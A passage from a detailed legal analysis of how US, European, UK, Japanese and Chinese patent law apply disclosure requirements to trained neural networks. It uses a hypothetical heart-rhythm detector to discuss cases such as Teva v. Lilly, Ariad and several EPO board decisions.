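Lourie looked for "blaze marks", an older case's term for the cuts that woodsmen make on trees to mark a trail. The nearest example in the application was a chain with a different amino acid, leucine, in third place. Seagen's expert testified that going from there to a chain of only glycine and phenylalanine would be a "straightforward leap". Lourie replied, "That which one must leap to is obviously not there." The lead inventor also weakened Seagen's case by admitting that he first saw such a chain, in a treatment of this type, in Enhertu. The claims therefore lost the 2004 date, and the earlier publication of Enhertu invalidated them. The court also found them not enabled because they covered any drug.

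Anyone who describes a network by ranges runs the same risk. Suppose the heart detector's specification allowed "from 2 to 100 layers, each with 8 to 1,024 units". That covers about 100,000 designs even if every layer has the same width. If a rival later succeeded with 34 layers of 64 units, the company could not rewrite its claim to cover that specific combination and keep its original filing date unless the specification had pointed to it in some way.

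### Teva v. Eli Lilly and the well-known class

One disclosed example can be enough to satisfy the written description requirement. Teva's patents covered treating headache with antibodies that block CGRP, a protein associated with headache. The antibodies had to be "humanized", meaning altered so that a patient's immune system would not reject them. The specification disclosed one humanized antibody. A jury found for Teva, but the trial judge ruled the patents invalid for lack of both written description and enablement. Judge Prost reversed that ruling in April 2026 in *Teva Pharmaceuticals International GmbH v. Eli Lilly and Company*.

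This was because Teva had claimed a use for the antibodies, not the antibodies themselves. Mouse antibodies against CGRP were well known, and a supplier sold one from a catalogue. Humanizing them was routine, and Lilly did not dispute that a reader of the specification would have understood that all of them treat headache. Much of the evidence came from Lilly, which had argued in an earlier challenge to Teva's other patents that such antibodies were "well known" and humanization "well-established". A company that attacks one patent as obvious can thus supply proof that a related one is adequately described.

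Prost relied on older cases. In *In re Herschler* (1979), an inventor found that the chemical DMSO carries other substances through the skin. The inventor could claim its use with steroids in general after describing one, because a skilled reader would have expected them all to pass through in the same way. In *University of Rochester v. G.D. Searle* (2004), by contrast, the patent claimed a method of inhibiting an enzyme by giving a patient a compound that inhibits it. Prost described this as claiming a way of doing X with "something that does X". The patent disclosed no such compound, and none was known.

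Lilly objected that the ruling "opens a truck-sized hole" in the law, as Law360's *Eli Lilly Urges Full Fed. Circ. To Scrap Teva's $177M IP Win* reported. Lilly had a point about the mouse antibodies, which the court counted in Teva's favour although they fell outside the claimed class of humanized antibodies. The full court declined to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Eli Lilly Loses Full Fed. Circ. Bid To Nix Teva's $177M IP*, one judge dissented, arguing that the ruling "creates confusion" about enablement for method claims.

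The result claim to the heart detector resembles Rochester's, because it covers detecting atrial fibrillation with any network that detects atrial fibrillation. A company's case could be closer to *Teva* if it invented something else that uses such networks, such as a way of timing blood-thinning drugs according to what a detector finds overnight. If detectors were already common and any good one would work, the specification might not have to describe many of them. But the company would need evidence that the detectors all work in the new setting, and the claim would still have to be patent-eligible.

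### Stating a result is not describing how to reach it

Software patents often fail because they describe an outcome but not the method for achieving it. *LizardTech v. Earth Resource Mapping* (2005) concerned the compression of large digital images. Software that handles such an image in tiles can leave visible seams between the tiles. The patent described one way to avoid seams, which was to keep running totals of certain values across the tile edges. One claim omitted that step and so covered every seamless method of the same general type. The Federal Circuit held the claim invalid, comparing it to an inventor who fully describes one fuel-efficient engine and then claims every fuel-efficient engine.

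In *Vasudevan Software v. MicroStrategy* (2015), the claims involved analysing data from incompatible databases. The Federal Circuit said that a specification must show that the inventor had a way to achieve the desired result. Describing the result is not enough, even if a skilled programmer could work out how to achieve it. The patent owner won that part of the appeal, although lawyers tend to cite the case against patent owners. The trial judge had ruled the patents invalid without a trial, and the Federal Circuit revived them because expert testimony left room for dispute about what the specification disclosed.

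The rule is easy to apply to a program that somebody wrote, because the programmer can list its steps. A trained network's steps are millions of multiplications and additions, and listing them explains nothing about heart rhythms. The inventor can instead describe the data, the objective and the rest of the training that produced those steps. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board accepted this kind of description in *Ex parte Kirti* (May 2021).

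The claims in *Kirti* recited a model trained on a stated subset of users to decide whether a user belonged to a group. The examiner objected that the specification contained no algorithm. The Board reversed because the specification described the type of model, the training method, the inputs and the desired outputs. A skilled person could choose a neural network or a linear regression, since the procedures for training either were well known.

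In *Ex parte Allen*, by contrast, the Board upheld the rejection in December 2021. The claimed method used language-processing software to list a patient's medications and then scored them to decide which to remove from the list. The specification did not explain how to calculate, weight or compare the scores. The weights could come from an expert or "may be learned through a machine learning process, or the like".

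Rao and Hopfinger (2026), in *Disclosing the undisclosable*, attribute the difference between *Kirti* and *Allen* to where the novelty lay. The learning in *Kirti* was conventional, but the scoring in *Allen* was the inventive part, so the applicants had to describe it. Bhattacharyya, Distefano and colleagues (2023), in *Examining U.S. and Europe Patent Disclosure for AI Inventions*, put more weight on detail. They note that the specification in *Allen* also named known techniques but did not connect them to the claimed result, while the one in *Kirti* described how to train and use a known model to produce that result. Both explanations fit, but the second is more useful to someone drafting a patent. The applicants in *Kirti* identified the examples from which the model would learn, whereas an applicant who writes only that a value "may be learned" omits what would determine that value.

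Not every panel has been as generous as the one in *Kirti*. *Meeting the Written Description Requirement for AI Algorithms* describes an appeal by Microsoft over software that recommends events to LinkedIn users. The claim applied a neural network to facts about users and events to score how relevant each event was. The specification listed nine ways of calculating the scores, including a neural network, but did not explain how the network would calculate them. The Board upheld the rejection, although the examiner had never alleged a lack of enablement. An engineer might well have been able to build the scoring network, but the applicant had not shown that it had one in mind beyond the name. The 2026 decision in *Husain*, the sonar case, is closer to *Kirti*, so applicants cannot be sure which approach a panel will take.

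### What do all atrial fibrillation detectors have in common?

To give a structural description of every network that detects atrial fibrillation, the company would have to name a structural feature that all of them share and other networks lack. Nobody has found such a feature, and there is little reason to expect one.

Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between beats irregular and removes the small wave that normally precedes each beat. One network could rely mostly on the intervals, another on the missing wave, and a third on some mixture, and all three might score 95%. They could also have different numbers of layers and kinds of connection. They share a function, which is to agree with cardiologists' labels most of the time.

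It probably isn't enough for the company to argue that a skilled person can "recognize" a member of the class by running it on the test recordings. A laboratory could also test whether a molecule reduces NF-κB activity, but the claims in *Ariad* were still invalid. The exception for a known correlation between structure and function doesn't help the company either, because an engineer cannot look at an unfamiliar table of 5 million weights and tell whether the network detects atrial fibrillation.

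Looking for a pattern in the weights runs into a further obstacle. Two lists of weights can look entirely different and define the same function. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output. Unit A multiplies the input by 2, and unit B multiplies it by 3. Each then replaces any negative result with zero. The output unit multiplies A's result by 5 and B's by −1 and adds them. For an input of 4, A gives 8 and B gives 12, so the output is

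5 × 8 − 1 × 12 = 28.

Written in order, the weights are 2, 3, 5, −1. Now swap the two hidden units and let each keep its own connections. The list becomes 3, 2, −1, 5, and the output is

−1 × 12 + 5 × 8 = 28.

Every entry in the list has changed, but the output is the same for every input, because adding numbers in a different order gives the same sum. (In a real computer, rounding can change the last decimal place.) A layer of 100 hidden units has 100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1 possible orders, a number with 158 digits, and the engineer can reorder each layer separately. With this kind of unit, the engineer can also double the weight going into a unit and halve the one coming out. Unit A's 2 and 5 would become 4 and 2.5, again with no effect on the output.

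A list of weights therefore does not by itself define a class of networks that behave alike. Read literally, it excludes an enormous number of networks that behave identically to the one listed, and it gives a reader no way to find those that behave similarly. Two successful detectors trained from different seeds might have different weights at every position and still give the same result for nearly every patient.

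To cover identical networks, the company can simply claim the listed weights "or any network obtained from them by reordering the hidden units within a layer". The class is vast, but a skilled person can check whether a network belongs to it by matching up the units, without running the network on any heart recordings. Its members therefore share a structural feature in the sense that *Ariad* requires. *Duke* and *Seagen* were decided more on the lack of any such guide than on the size of the class. This wording would stop a competitor from avoiding infringement by reordering the units, but it would not cover a new network that the competitor trained.

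### Possessing a network that nobody has trained

A company might file its application once its engineers have settled the architecture and training recipe, before paying to train the network. *Ariad* allows this in principle, because a specification needs no working examples and the inventor need not have built the invention, as long as the text identifies it in a definite way.

The claim to the weights cannot meet the written description requirement at that stage. The data, the training recipe and the seed may already determine the weights, but nobody yet knows what the weights are, and in *Seagen* Judge Lourie repeated the principle that "one cannot describe what one has not conceived".

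The recipe claim is more promising because the company can fully describe everything the claim uses to define its networks. A challenger could cite *Fiers v. Revel* (1993), which *Ariad* cites for the point that describing a method of obtaining DNA does not describe the DNA. But the claim in *Fiers* covered the DNA regardless of how it was made, while the recipe claim covers only networks produced by the described procedure. The harder question is whether the company knew that the procedure would produce a detector. If the architecture is standard and similar networks have learned similar tasks, a skilled reader would probably accept that it knew. The Board's reasoning in *Kirti* applies equally to a model that nobody has trained, because it depended on what a skilled person could build from the text. With a new architecture, the company has only a hypothesis, as the inventors in *Ariad*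 did with their proposed molecules.

An untrained network is much harder to defend when the patent states an accuracy. Engineers can guess that a network will do well, but they cannot calculate that it will score 95% on 10,000 particular recordings, so the figure is a target until the network is trained. Training the network a month after filing and reaching 96% would not help, because the court in *Ariad* disregarded evidence that skilled workers had put the inventors' teaching into practice soon after the filing date.

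### The four claims and possession

The weights claim meets the written description requirement if the specification contains the numbers. The claim covers one species, and the company has described it as exactly as a formula describes a molecule.

The recipe claim should also pass if the company has trained the network. Its members differ only because of their seeds, so the twenty runs that would support enablement would also serve as representative species. Access to the recordings was the claim's weak point under enablement, but it matters less for possession, because a specification can show that the company had 200,000 labelled recordings, where they came from and how cardiologists labelled them, without providing them. The company could therefore describe the recipe claim adequately and still fail to enable it, the reverse of the chemist's problem with propyl and butyl.

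Only accuracy separates the networks covered by the architecture claim from those outside it, because untrained and badly trained networks have the same layout. The layout therefore doesn't work as a common structural feature, and the company would have to rely on representative species. It has only one network, trained on one set of patients by one method. The rival hospital's network, trained differently on other patients, would be a very different species. Good results across several hospitals, training methods and levels of accuracy would improve the company's position considerably. The company could also point out that its network at least shares a layout with the rival's. In *AbbVie v. Janssen* (2014) the Federal Circuit counted it against a patent owner that no disclosed antibody was structurally similar to the one its competitor sold, although Prost reads that case as setting no fixed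 rule.

The result claim fails because it offers no common structure, and a single network cannot represent designs that have nothing in common with it. Adding ten networks, each of a different design, would give the company a better list of species, but the claim would still cover every design that somebody else thinks of later. The court in *Ariad* criticised claims like this, which describe a problem and then cover all of its solutions.

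## Sufficiency of disclosure in Europe: carrying out the invention across the claim

To meet the European requirement of sufficiency of disclosure, a patent must enable the skilled person to carry out the invention across the claim without undue burden, using the whole patent and the common general knowledge at the filing date. According to Part F of the EPO's examination guidelines, explaining well-known ancillary features is "neither necessary nor desirable", but the applicant must describe every essential feature in enough detail for the skilled person to put the invention into practice.

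EPO examiners apply this test first. Competitors can oppose a patent within nine months of its grant, and the losing side can take the result to the EPO's boards of appeal. One board's decision does not bind another, as the patent firm Maucher Jenkins notes in *Sufficiency of disclosure for AI inventions*. In five decisions between 2020 and 2025, boards examined patents or applications whose owners had disclosed little about their learned models.

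### Missing training data

The earliest of the five, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0161/18 (Äquivalenter Aortendruck/ARC SEIBERSDORF)* (2020), involved an invention much like the heart detector. Doctors can use the pressure in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, to calculate how much blood the heart pumps. Pressure is easier to measure farther from the heart, but the pulse changes shape on the way there. The applicant claimed a method that uses a trained neural network to convert the pressure curve measured there into the equivalent aortic curve, and then calculates the heart's output from the result.

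According to the application, the training data should cover patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health, so that the network would not become too specialised. The board found this inadequate because the application did not disclose which input data were suitable for training, or even one suitable dataset. A skilled person could not repeat the training and so could not carry out the invention.

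The board's reasoning on this point takes up one paragraph, and nobody argued against it. The examiners had refused the application only for obviousness. The board raised the disclosure objection itself in a preliminary opinion, and the applicant asked for a decision on the file without replying. The application would have failed anyway, because researchers had published a neural network for the same conversion in 2001.

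Maucher Jenkins, in *The misunderstood classic*, argues that the board was too strict. The application described a fully connected network trained by backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight should change. It also said the training data were pairs of outer and aortic pressure signals. Engineers had known such networks since the 1980s, so the firm thinks they could have put the data into a usable format. The USPTO granted a patent on the same invention and saw no problem with enablement.

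The French patent specialist Francis Hagel defended decision T 0161/18 in *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data*. Hagel argued that an inventor owes the public a usable disclosure in return for exclusive rights, and that a network can only be as good as the data it learns from. EPO examiners outside chemistry and pharmaceuticals, Hagel thought, had paid the requirement little attention, so some applicants received patents without explaining a critical component. But Hagel did not want applicants to publish their datasets. Software applicants had once filed their source code, until the EPO accepted a description from which a programmer could write it. Applicants could similarly explain how to select and process suitable recordings.

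Hagel's general argument is sound, but it does not settle whether this application disclosed too little. An engineer who knew that the data were paired pressure signals still had to decide how many patients to record and how to align the two curves. The 2001 paper suggests that specialists could solve such problems four years before the applicant's priority date. This supports the critics on disclosure, although the same paper made the invention obvious.

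The same board went further in *T 1191/19 (Neuronal plasticity/INSTITUTGUTTMANN)* (2022). The claimed method predicts how well a patient will do with a brain rehabilitation exercise, so that a therapist can keep or change the exercise. Two classifiers each make a prediction from a database of earlier patients, and a further model learns how to choose between or combine their predictions, a technique called meta-learning.

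The application gave the general scheme but no example of training or validation data, and it did not state how many patients the database needed for a meaningful prediction. It also omitted the rules for training the classifiers and the networks' layout, activation functions and stopping conditions. The board called the disclosure "more like an invitation to a research programme", a phrase that the EPO later put into its guidelines.

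The applicant had cited a published paper describing the meta-learning scheme it used, to show that the terms in its claim were clear. The board took that paper as its starting point for assessing inventive step, the European counterpart of non-obviousness, and found nothing inventive in applying the scheme to rehabilitation. The appeal board in *Husain* had hinted at the same risk in the United States. The applicant did not answer the disclosure objection here either, so neither decision tested the boards' view against opposing arguments.

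### Can the network work it out for itself?

The owner of a steelmaking patent did defend it in *T 1669/21* (2024). Steelmakers hold molten metal in vessels lined with heat-resistant material, which wears away with use. The claimed method collects data on the lining's materials and initial thickness, production (such as temperatures and the composition of the melt), how workers fill and empty the vessel, and the thickness that remains after use. It builds a "computational model" from these data, adapts the model by regression analysis and uses it to calculate the wear. The EPO's opposition division had revoked the patent, and the owner appealed.

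The owner said that the model was a machine-learning model. The board disagreed, because regression can fit the coefficients of an ordinary formula, not only the weights of a network. The claim therefore covered formulas too, and the patent did not suggest any. That alone was enough for the claim to fail, but the board also considered the case where the model was a neural network.

The patent mentioned a neural network in one dependent claim, which adds a detail to a broader claim. It did not give the network's layout, the functions its units compute or the learning method. The owner replied that machine learning had advanced so quickly that choosing a model was now common knowledge, and cited textbooks and a free software library. The board thought these sources showed how many models there were to choose from, but not what a model needed in order to predict lining wear.

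The inputs were just as loosely defined. Terms such as "material properties" and "metallurgical parameters" each cover many possible measurements, and the patent did not specify whether to record a changing temperature as a curve, an average or a final value. If a claim named ten categories with five possible measurements in each, choosing one measurement from every category would give 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, sets of inputs. To test even one set, an engineer has to collect the data, build and train a model, and check its predictions.

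The owner's main argument was that a learning system makes this effort unnecessary, because training finds the relationship between inputs and wear without anyone having to understand it, and reduces the influence of irrelevant inputs. Only someone who wanted to know the causes of the wear would need a research programme. The board was willing to assume that training filters out irrelevant inputs, but training cannot make up for a missing important input. Without a worked example, nobody could tell whether the listed categories included every important input.

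The owner also suggested training the model on data from a steel plant's normal operation, a source the patent had not proposed. Because plants try to keep their processes constant, such data may vary too little for a model to learn from, and it could pick up chance correlations instead. The board concluded that the patent offered little more than the idea of linking inputs to outputs through a "black box" and the assumption that success would follow by itself.

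The board accepted that a claim may include some versions that do not work, provided the patent contains enough information for a reader to find suitable alternatives with reasonable effort. It took this condition from G 1/03, a decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles important questions of law for the other boards. The steel patent gave readers no criteria for choosing alternatives.

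The heart detector's specification is much more definite. Its input is one kind of recording, its output is the probability of one condition, and the company has trained a network and measured its accuracy. If the company had claimed a network that assesses "heart health" from "physiological data", it would have had much the same problem as the steel patent's owner.

### One working example and a much broader claim

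Waste incinerators burn more evenly if the operators know what is in the pit. Ebara, a Japanese engineering company, patented a device that estimates the pit's contents from pictures. The opposition division upheld the patent, and Ebara's competitor Hitachi Zosen Inova appealed. In *T 0048/24*, a five-member board revoked the patent on 13 November 2025.

The claimed device generates training data associated with an image of waste, builds a model by learning from the data, and takes "data of" a new image and outputs a "value representing composition of the waste". According to the board, "data of" an image could be the raw picture, features extracted from it or an average colour. The value could be how easily the waste burns, its density, its water content or whether it contains something that should not go into the incinerator. The precision could range from three labels (high, medium and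 low calorific value) to an index from 0 to 100 in steps of 1%. The claim did not limit the type of model.

The specification gave the formula *y* = *f*(*x*, θ), where θ are the adjustable parameters. This is the same relation as the heart detector's *p* = *f*(*x*; *w*), and it fits practically every form of machine learning. The specification then listed well-known techniques. It gave no example that combined a particular input with a particular output, no training details for any model and no accuracy figure.

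About five weeks before the decision, Ebara filed an "Annex 1" with sample images, statistics on the training data, details of the algorithm and learning process, and an accuracy measurement. It argued that the annex only confirmed what skilled readers already knew, namely that human operators sort waste into the three calorific labels by eye and that convolutional neural networks, a type well suited to images, could learn to imitate them.

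The board accepted that Annex 1 showed "one way" in which the invention could work, but added that this information was neither in the patent nor, in all its details, part of common general knowledge. Hitachi Zosen Inova had objected to the late filing. The board left open whether to admit the annex, because it would not have made the disclosure sufficient for the whole claim. One successful sorter with three labels does not show how to reach steps of 1% or how to estimate water content. The patent did not identify which types of data or model were more promising, so a reader would have had to try the possible combinations one at a time.

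The board found the burden undue because the reader had no guidance on where in the claimed range to start. The breadth of the claim would not have been enough on its own, and neither would the work involved in each trial. Ebara could have provided guidance by reporting two or three systems with different outputs and explaining why it had chosen each model.

Hitachi Zosen Inova tried to turn earlier decisions into a checklist for machine learning, drawing four criteria from T 1669/21, including a specific example and a specific model. The board rejected this, seeing no reason to treat machine learning differently from other fields. It also did not want its own reasoning used as a set of criteria. In its view, the 2020 decision T 161/18 could not supply criteria because it did not explain in detail what information was missing. This gave some support to critics of T 161/18, though the board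 did not say that the outcome of that decision was wrong.

An applicant therefore does not have to specify everything. The board said that clearly defined inputs and outputs might let a reader work out what kind of model to use. A well-defined model might similarly show which tasks it suits. Managing IP's *Shedding light on the black box*, a law firm's commentary on six board decisions, concludes that Article 83 does not require an applicant to disclose every detail of the model, the training and the accompanying parameters.

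The board also rejected Ebara's "auxiliary requests", the narrower sets of claims that a patent owner at the EPO can file in case the board rejects the main set. One of these requests specified two alternative sources of training data. The board found the first alternative insufficiently disclosed and did not examine the second, because a claim with one insufficiently disclosed alternative fails as a whole.

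### Evidence filed after the application

Ebara's annex raises the question of how far later experiments can make up for a thin specification. In G 2/21 (2023), a case about a mixture of insecticides, the Enlarged Board held that a board may not disregard evidence of a technical effect merely because the owner produced it after filing. The owner may rely on the effect for inventive step if a skilled person would have derived it from the original application, as part of its technical teaching and of the same invention.

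The Enlarged Board allowed much less room for later data under Article 83. If a claim covers a medical treatment and the application does not make its effect credible, later data cannot cure the defect. The heart detector diagnoses and does not treat, so this statement does not apply to it directly. But for every invention, the application must already contain the teaching. The company could file results from twenty more seeds to answer a challenger who doubts that the disclosed recipe works, but not to introduce a filtering step that the recipe had left out.

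Whether an effect matters for sufficiency under Article 83 or for inventive step depends largely on the claim. If the claim requires the effect, the disclosure is insufficient unless a reader can achieve it. If the claim does not mention the effect but the applicant relies on it to show that the invention is not obvious, failure to achieve it counts against inventive step. A company could therefore avoid an insufficiency objection by deleting "95%" from its claim, but then face an objection to inventive step.

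Google met the second kind of objection in *T 1425/21* (2024). Its application concerned distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one so that it can run with less memory. Classification models usually produce a raw score *z* for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the formula

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

where *T* is called the temperature. Suppose that a large heart model gives atrial fibrillation a score of 4 and normal rhythm a score of 2. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At *T* = 4 they are 0.62 and 0.38, so the small model gets a stronger signal about the less likely answer. Google claimed training a small model in this way, at a higher temperature than in later use, so that its output "matches" the large model's. The claim covered any two models as long as the smaller one had a different architecture and fewer parameters.

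Google argued that the small model would save memory and classify equally well. The board agreed about the memory but not about the accuracy. It read "matches" as an aim that the training might not achieve. A model can be too small for its task, and the application did not explain how to set the temperature or what accuracy to expect. Google had not shown the alleged technical effect for all the pairs of models the claim covered, so the claim lacked an inventive step and the appeal failed.

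The board then discussed Article 83 "for the sake of argument", stating that its decision did not rely on this objection. Google had read "matches" to mean that the small model must really perform as well as the large one. On that reading, the board said, a reader of the application would have to find suitable pairs of models for every classification task. The application contained no example of such a pair and no results. Google replied that the field moved so quickly that details would soon be out of date, and that skilled engineers could choose models with a few routine tests. The board disagreed, saying that Google had only sketched an idea and that putting it into practice across the whole claim would require a separate research programme.

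These remarks indicate how the board might treat a performance requirement, though they are not a ruling that distillation was insufficiently disclosed. Google had argued that pairs which failed to match fell outside the claim, so every pair within it worked. The board answered that a claim cannot be read as excluding whatever turns out not to work. An applicant who writes "with an accuracy of at least 95%" should expect the same answer, because the figure excludes less accurate networks without helping the reader to reach that accuracy.

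### What the EPO's guidelines ask for

In March 2024, the EPO added passages on training data to its guidelines. Section F-III, 3, on insufficient disclosure, now covers applications that describe their mathematics and training data in too little detail for a reader to obtain the technical effect across the whole claim. *Why US companies should encourage close collaboration between their US and European attorneys* (Todd and Hall, 2024) quotes this passage and one in section G-II, 3.3.1, on mathematical methods, which allows an applicant to establish a technical effect with explanations, mathematical proof or experimental data. The applicant does not need comprehensive proof, but mere allegations are not enough.

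If the effect depends on particular characteristics of the training dataset, the application must disclose those characteristics unless a skilled person could determine them without undue burden. The guidelines add that applicants generally need not disclose the dataset itself. This is close to what Hagel proposed in 2020, and it makes the requirement milder than the wording of T 161/18 suggests.

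US practitioners writing on JD Supra nevertheless saw the 2024 changes as a sign of "further hostility" towards AI patents in an office that was already strict. They were right to expect more objections. Reddie & Grose's *EPO examiners now raising insufficiency objections to AI inventions* quotes one examiner's objection that the description did not explain in enough detail how to use a machine-learning module for the claimed determinations. But the requirement concerns information that the inventor usually has. A company that trained a network knows where its recordings came from, and describing them is far less burdensome than releasing them.

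The 2025 edition of the EPO Guidelines expanded the section on mathematical methods without fundamentally changing it, according to Boult Wade Tennant's *Updates to EPO guidelines relating to artificial intelligence*. Murgitroyd's *EPO guidelines for examination* notes that the current edition has applied since 1 April 2026. This edition expands the guidance on insufficient disclosure in AI. According to Marks & Clerk's summary of the change, a skilled person who follows the application must get repeatable results, and the application must make it credible that the invention can achieve any purpose or technical effect stated in the claim.

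A "repeatable" result need not be identical each time, since a board had already held in T 281/86 that readers do not have to be able to reproduce an example exactly. For the heart detector, it should be enough that an engineer who follows the patent's instructions reliably gets a network of about the stated accuracy. The guidelines direct examiners but do not bind the boards, so a company that satisfies its examiner could still lose to an opponent on appeal.

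### The United Kingdom

British courts decide independently whether a patent is valid in the United Kingdom, even if the EPO granted it. The leading case on broad claims is the Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Regeneron v. Kymab*, which concerned mice genetically modified to make antibodies with human parts. Patients' immune systems tolerate such antibodies better, but earlier mice of this kind tended to have weakened immune systems. Regeneron solved this by combining the human gene segments that determine what an antibody binds to with the mouse's own constant segments.

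The idea worked and proved very valuable, but at the priority date scientists could insert only a small part of the human segments, while Regeneron's claims covered mice with any amount, up to the full set. The Court of Appeal had upheld the patent because the invention's benefit extended to every mouse in the range, including those nobody could yet make. The Supreme Court reversed by four votes to one. Lord Briggs wrote that the disclosure must enable the skilled person to make substantially all the types of product within the claim, and that a general benefit shared by the whole class does not make up for products the skilled person cannot make.

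The court allowed for trivial exceptions, so an owner does not have to enable a range defined by something irrelevant, such as the length of the mouse's tail. The owner must enable a range defined by a factor that significantly affects how useful the product is for its purpose. The amount of human gene material was such a factor, because more segments meant a greater variety of antibodies.

If the number of units in a layer of a heart detector made no difference to the result, it might be like the length of the mouse's tail. Accuracy is clearly a relevant range. A detector that is 99% accurate makes one error in a hundred recordings, while one that is 95% accurate makes five. If the company can teach others to make only the second, a British court would probably not let it claim both. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in *Amgen* three years later.

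The UK Intellectual Property Office applies the ordinary test of sufficiency to AI and decides case by case how much of the training data, if any, an applicant must disclose. The January 2025 version of its *Guidelines for examining patent applications relating to artificial intelligence (AI)* treats decisions of the EPO's boards as persuasive but not binding. The guidelines distinguish "applied AI", which uses AI techniques in another field, from "core AI", which improves the techniques themselves. The heart detector would normally be applied AI. If its architecture is a real advance that also helps with other tasks, the company could present it as core AI, but would then have to enable a much wider range of uses.

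### The four claims under the European test

The weights claim is sufficiently disclosed in both Europe and the United Kingdom, because describing "one way" of carrying out the invention also describes the whole claim, and the company's test result makes it credible that the network detects atrial fibrillation.

The recipe claim needs redrafting because, as under US enablement, its weak point is the reader's access to the recordings. The guidelines' general rule that applicants may keep their datasets private does not help a claim that defines its networks by those recordings. The company could instead claim networks trained on recordings with certain characteristics, such as their length, electrode placement, patient mix and the cardiologists' labelling procedure. A reader could then collect new recordings that fit the description.

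This wording works only if the company has found the characteristics that matter. If, for example, accuracy falls from 95% to 88% when the company leaves out recordings from one make of machine, the variety of machines is important and the company should say so in the specification. The applicant in T 161/18 had asked for a broad mix of patients, but the board still found the application insufficient, so the company should give details and ideally show that the recipe also works on a second collection of recordings. An occasional seed that leads to a poor network should not matter, since the board in T 48/24 accepted that individual outliers do not make a disclosure insufficient.

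The architecture claim is the hardest to decide. It is much stronger than Ebara's claim because its inputs, outputs and network layout are well defined. It also covers networks trained by methods that the company never described. This is a lesser obstacle because a product claim normally covers the product however a competitor makes it, and the owner does not have to teach every method of production. The company does have to show that its own training method lets readers produce the networks across the claim.

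The difficulty is again the range from 95% to 100%. In T 487/89, which concerned a synthetic fibre, an EPO board accepted minimum strength values with no upper limit because the aim was to get as high as the claim's other features allowed. By that reasoning, "at least 95%" would mean 95% or whatever better result the architecture can reach. The waste patent can also be distinguished because it expressly described an index in steps of 1%, whereas the heart patent does not promise any figure above 95%. An opponent would reply that the company's only example is at the very bottom of its range. The claim might survive at the EPO if further runs had reached, say, 97% and nobody could show that the architecture was capable of more. Its prospects are worse in the United Kingdom because of the relevant-range rule from *Regeneron*.

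The company should include its fallback positions in the application when it files, because the Convention does not allow an owner to add new subject matter later. If the text mentions accuracy from 95% to 97% and the preferred training method, the company can narrow its claim during an opposition.

The result claim should fail in both places because it leaves the reader to find the architecture, the data and the training method. The company's best argument would come from antibody patents. The Swiss patent attorney Bucher explains in *Antibody Claims* that the EPO still grants broad claims to antibodies defined by what they do, on the assumption that finding more of them is routine. The company could argue that training another heart network is routine too. Bucher's criticism of the practice also shows the risk of this argument, since the EPO regards alternative antibodies that anyone could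 find with known techniques as obvious. If any engineer could train a detector from known designs without guidance, the company would have enabled its claim but lost the inventive step.

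## Disclosure rules in Japan, China, Korea, India and Brazil

Patent laws outside the United States and Europe generally contain the same basic rule, that the description must let a skilled person carry out the invention. In 2022 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) asked its member states how they apply this rule to particular technologies, including AI. According to their answers, published in WIPO's *Further Study on the Sufficiency of Disclosure (Part I)* (2022), no national law set extra disclosure requirements for AI, and courts had decided very few cases. Patent offices have filled in the details with guidelines and worked examples, which guide examiners but do not bind the courts.

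### Japan: a link between input and output

The Japan Patent Office's examination handbook includes hypothetical AI patent applications, each with a verdict. The office published five in 2017, ten in 2019 and ten more in March 2024 (JPO, 2024).

Case 46 concerns a system that predicts how sweet a person's vegetables will be from a picture of the person's face. The system trains a network on growers' portraits paired with the sugar content of their vegetables. The description names a suitable type of network and a known training method. It also asserts that faces and sugar content are correlated, but gives no evidence, such as a relationship between sugar content and nose width or head length, so the application fails the enablement requirement.

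An engineer could easily follow this description and train the network. With fifty growers, the network might memorise which face goes with which harvest. But nobody would have any reason to expect a sensible answer for the fifty-first grower, so the engineer would have built a network without obtaining the invention.

Case 47 passes, although its description is no more explicit about the relationship in the data. The invention is a business planning tool that estimates a product's future sales from web advertising and online mentions, using a model trained on similar products. A skilled person can presume that advertising and publicity affect sales, so the applicant does not have to prove it. The JPO reaches the same result in Case 48, which involves a self-driving car that monitors its driver.

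According to *AI Related Inventions in Japan* (2024), a summary by the Japanese patent attorneys' association (JPAA), an applicant can establish the link by relying on common knowledge, by explaining it or supporting it with statistics in the description, or by reporting how well the trained model performed. The handbook illustrates the last two. In Case 49, the invention estimates body weight from height and face shape. The description reports a statistical relationship for only one feature, the angle of the face's outline, so the claim limited to that angle passes and the claim to any feature of face shape fails. In Case 50, a model predicts whether a substance will cause an allergic skin reaction, and the applicant's test of its predictions supports only the narrower of the two claims.

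The Japan Patent Office (JPO) does not automatically accept a model's output as evidence. In its Case 51, an applicant claims a glue based on a trained model's prediction that it will reach 30% of its 24-hour strength within five minutes. The applicant neither made the glue nor checked the model's accuracy. The JPO refuses the claim because nobody in the field accepted such predictions in place of experiments.

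The heart detector easily satisfies the Japanese test, since cardiologists already diagnose atrial fibrillation from the same recordings. If the company claimed a network that detects diabetes from them, it would need to report results. But the test mainly concerns whether a network can learn the task rather than how to train a good one. Case 47 passes without a disclosed network layout, so requiring a link would not by itself defeat the result claim.

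The accuracy figure is a bigger obstacle. Japan has a separate support requirement, under which a claim may not go beyond what the description shows. According to the JPO's training slides, a claim may extend only as far as a skilled person would recognise that the invention solves its problem. One network that scored 95% hardly shows that every other design would solve it.

In Japan, the company should word its weights claim to cover a program that makes a computer process heart recordings with the listed weights. The EPO's *Examination practices on AI-related inventions* (2023), which collects answers from the world's five largest patent offices, gives two versions of a Japanese example, a trained model that analyses hotel reputations. The model is eligible for a patent if the claim covers something that makes a computer perform the analysis, but not if it covers only a set of parameters.

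### China: layers, training steps and parameters

The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) amended its examination guidelines with effect from 1 January 2026. The amending order, *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025), added the most specific list of what a description should contain of any office discussed here. If an invention involves building or training an AI model, the description should generally set out the model's necessary modules, layers or connections, and the specific steps and parameters needed for training. If the invention applies a model in a particular field, the description should explain how the model fits that field and how its inputs and outputs are chosen, to show how they are related.

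In this passage, "parameters" most naturally means settings such as the step size and the number of passes through the data, not the weights that training produces. The word "generally" also gives examiners some discretion, and the first of two new examples shows how they may use it.

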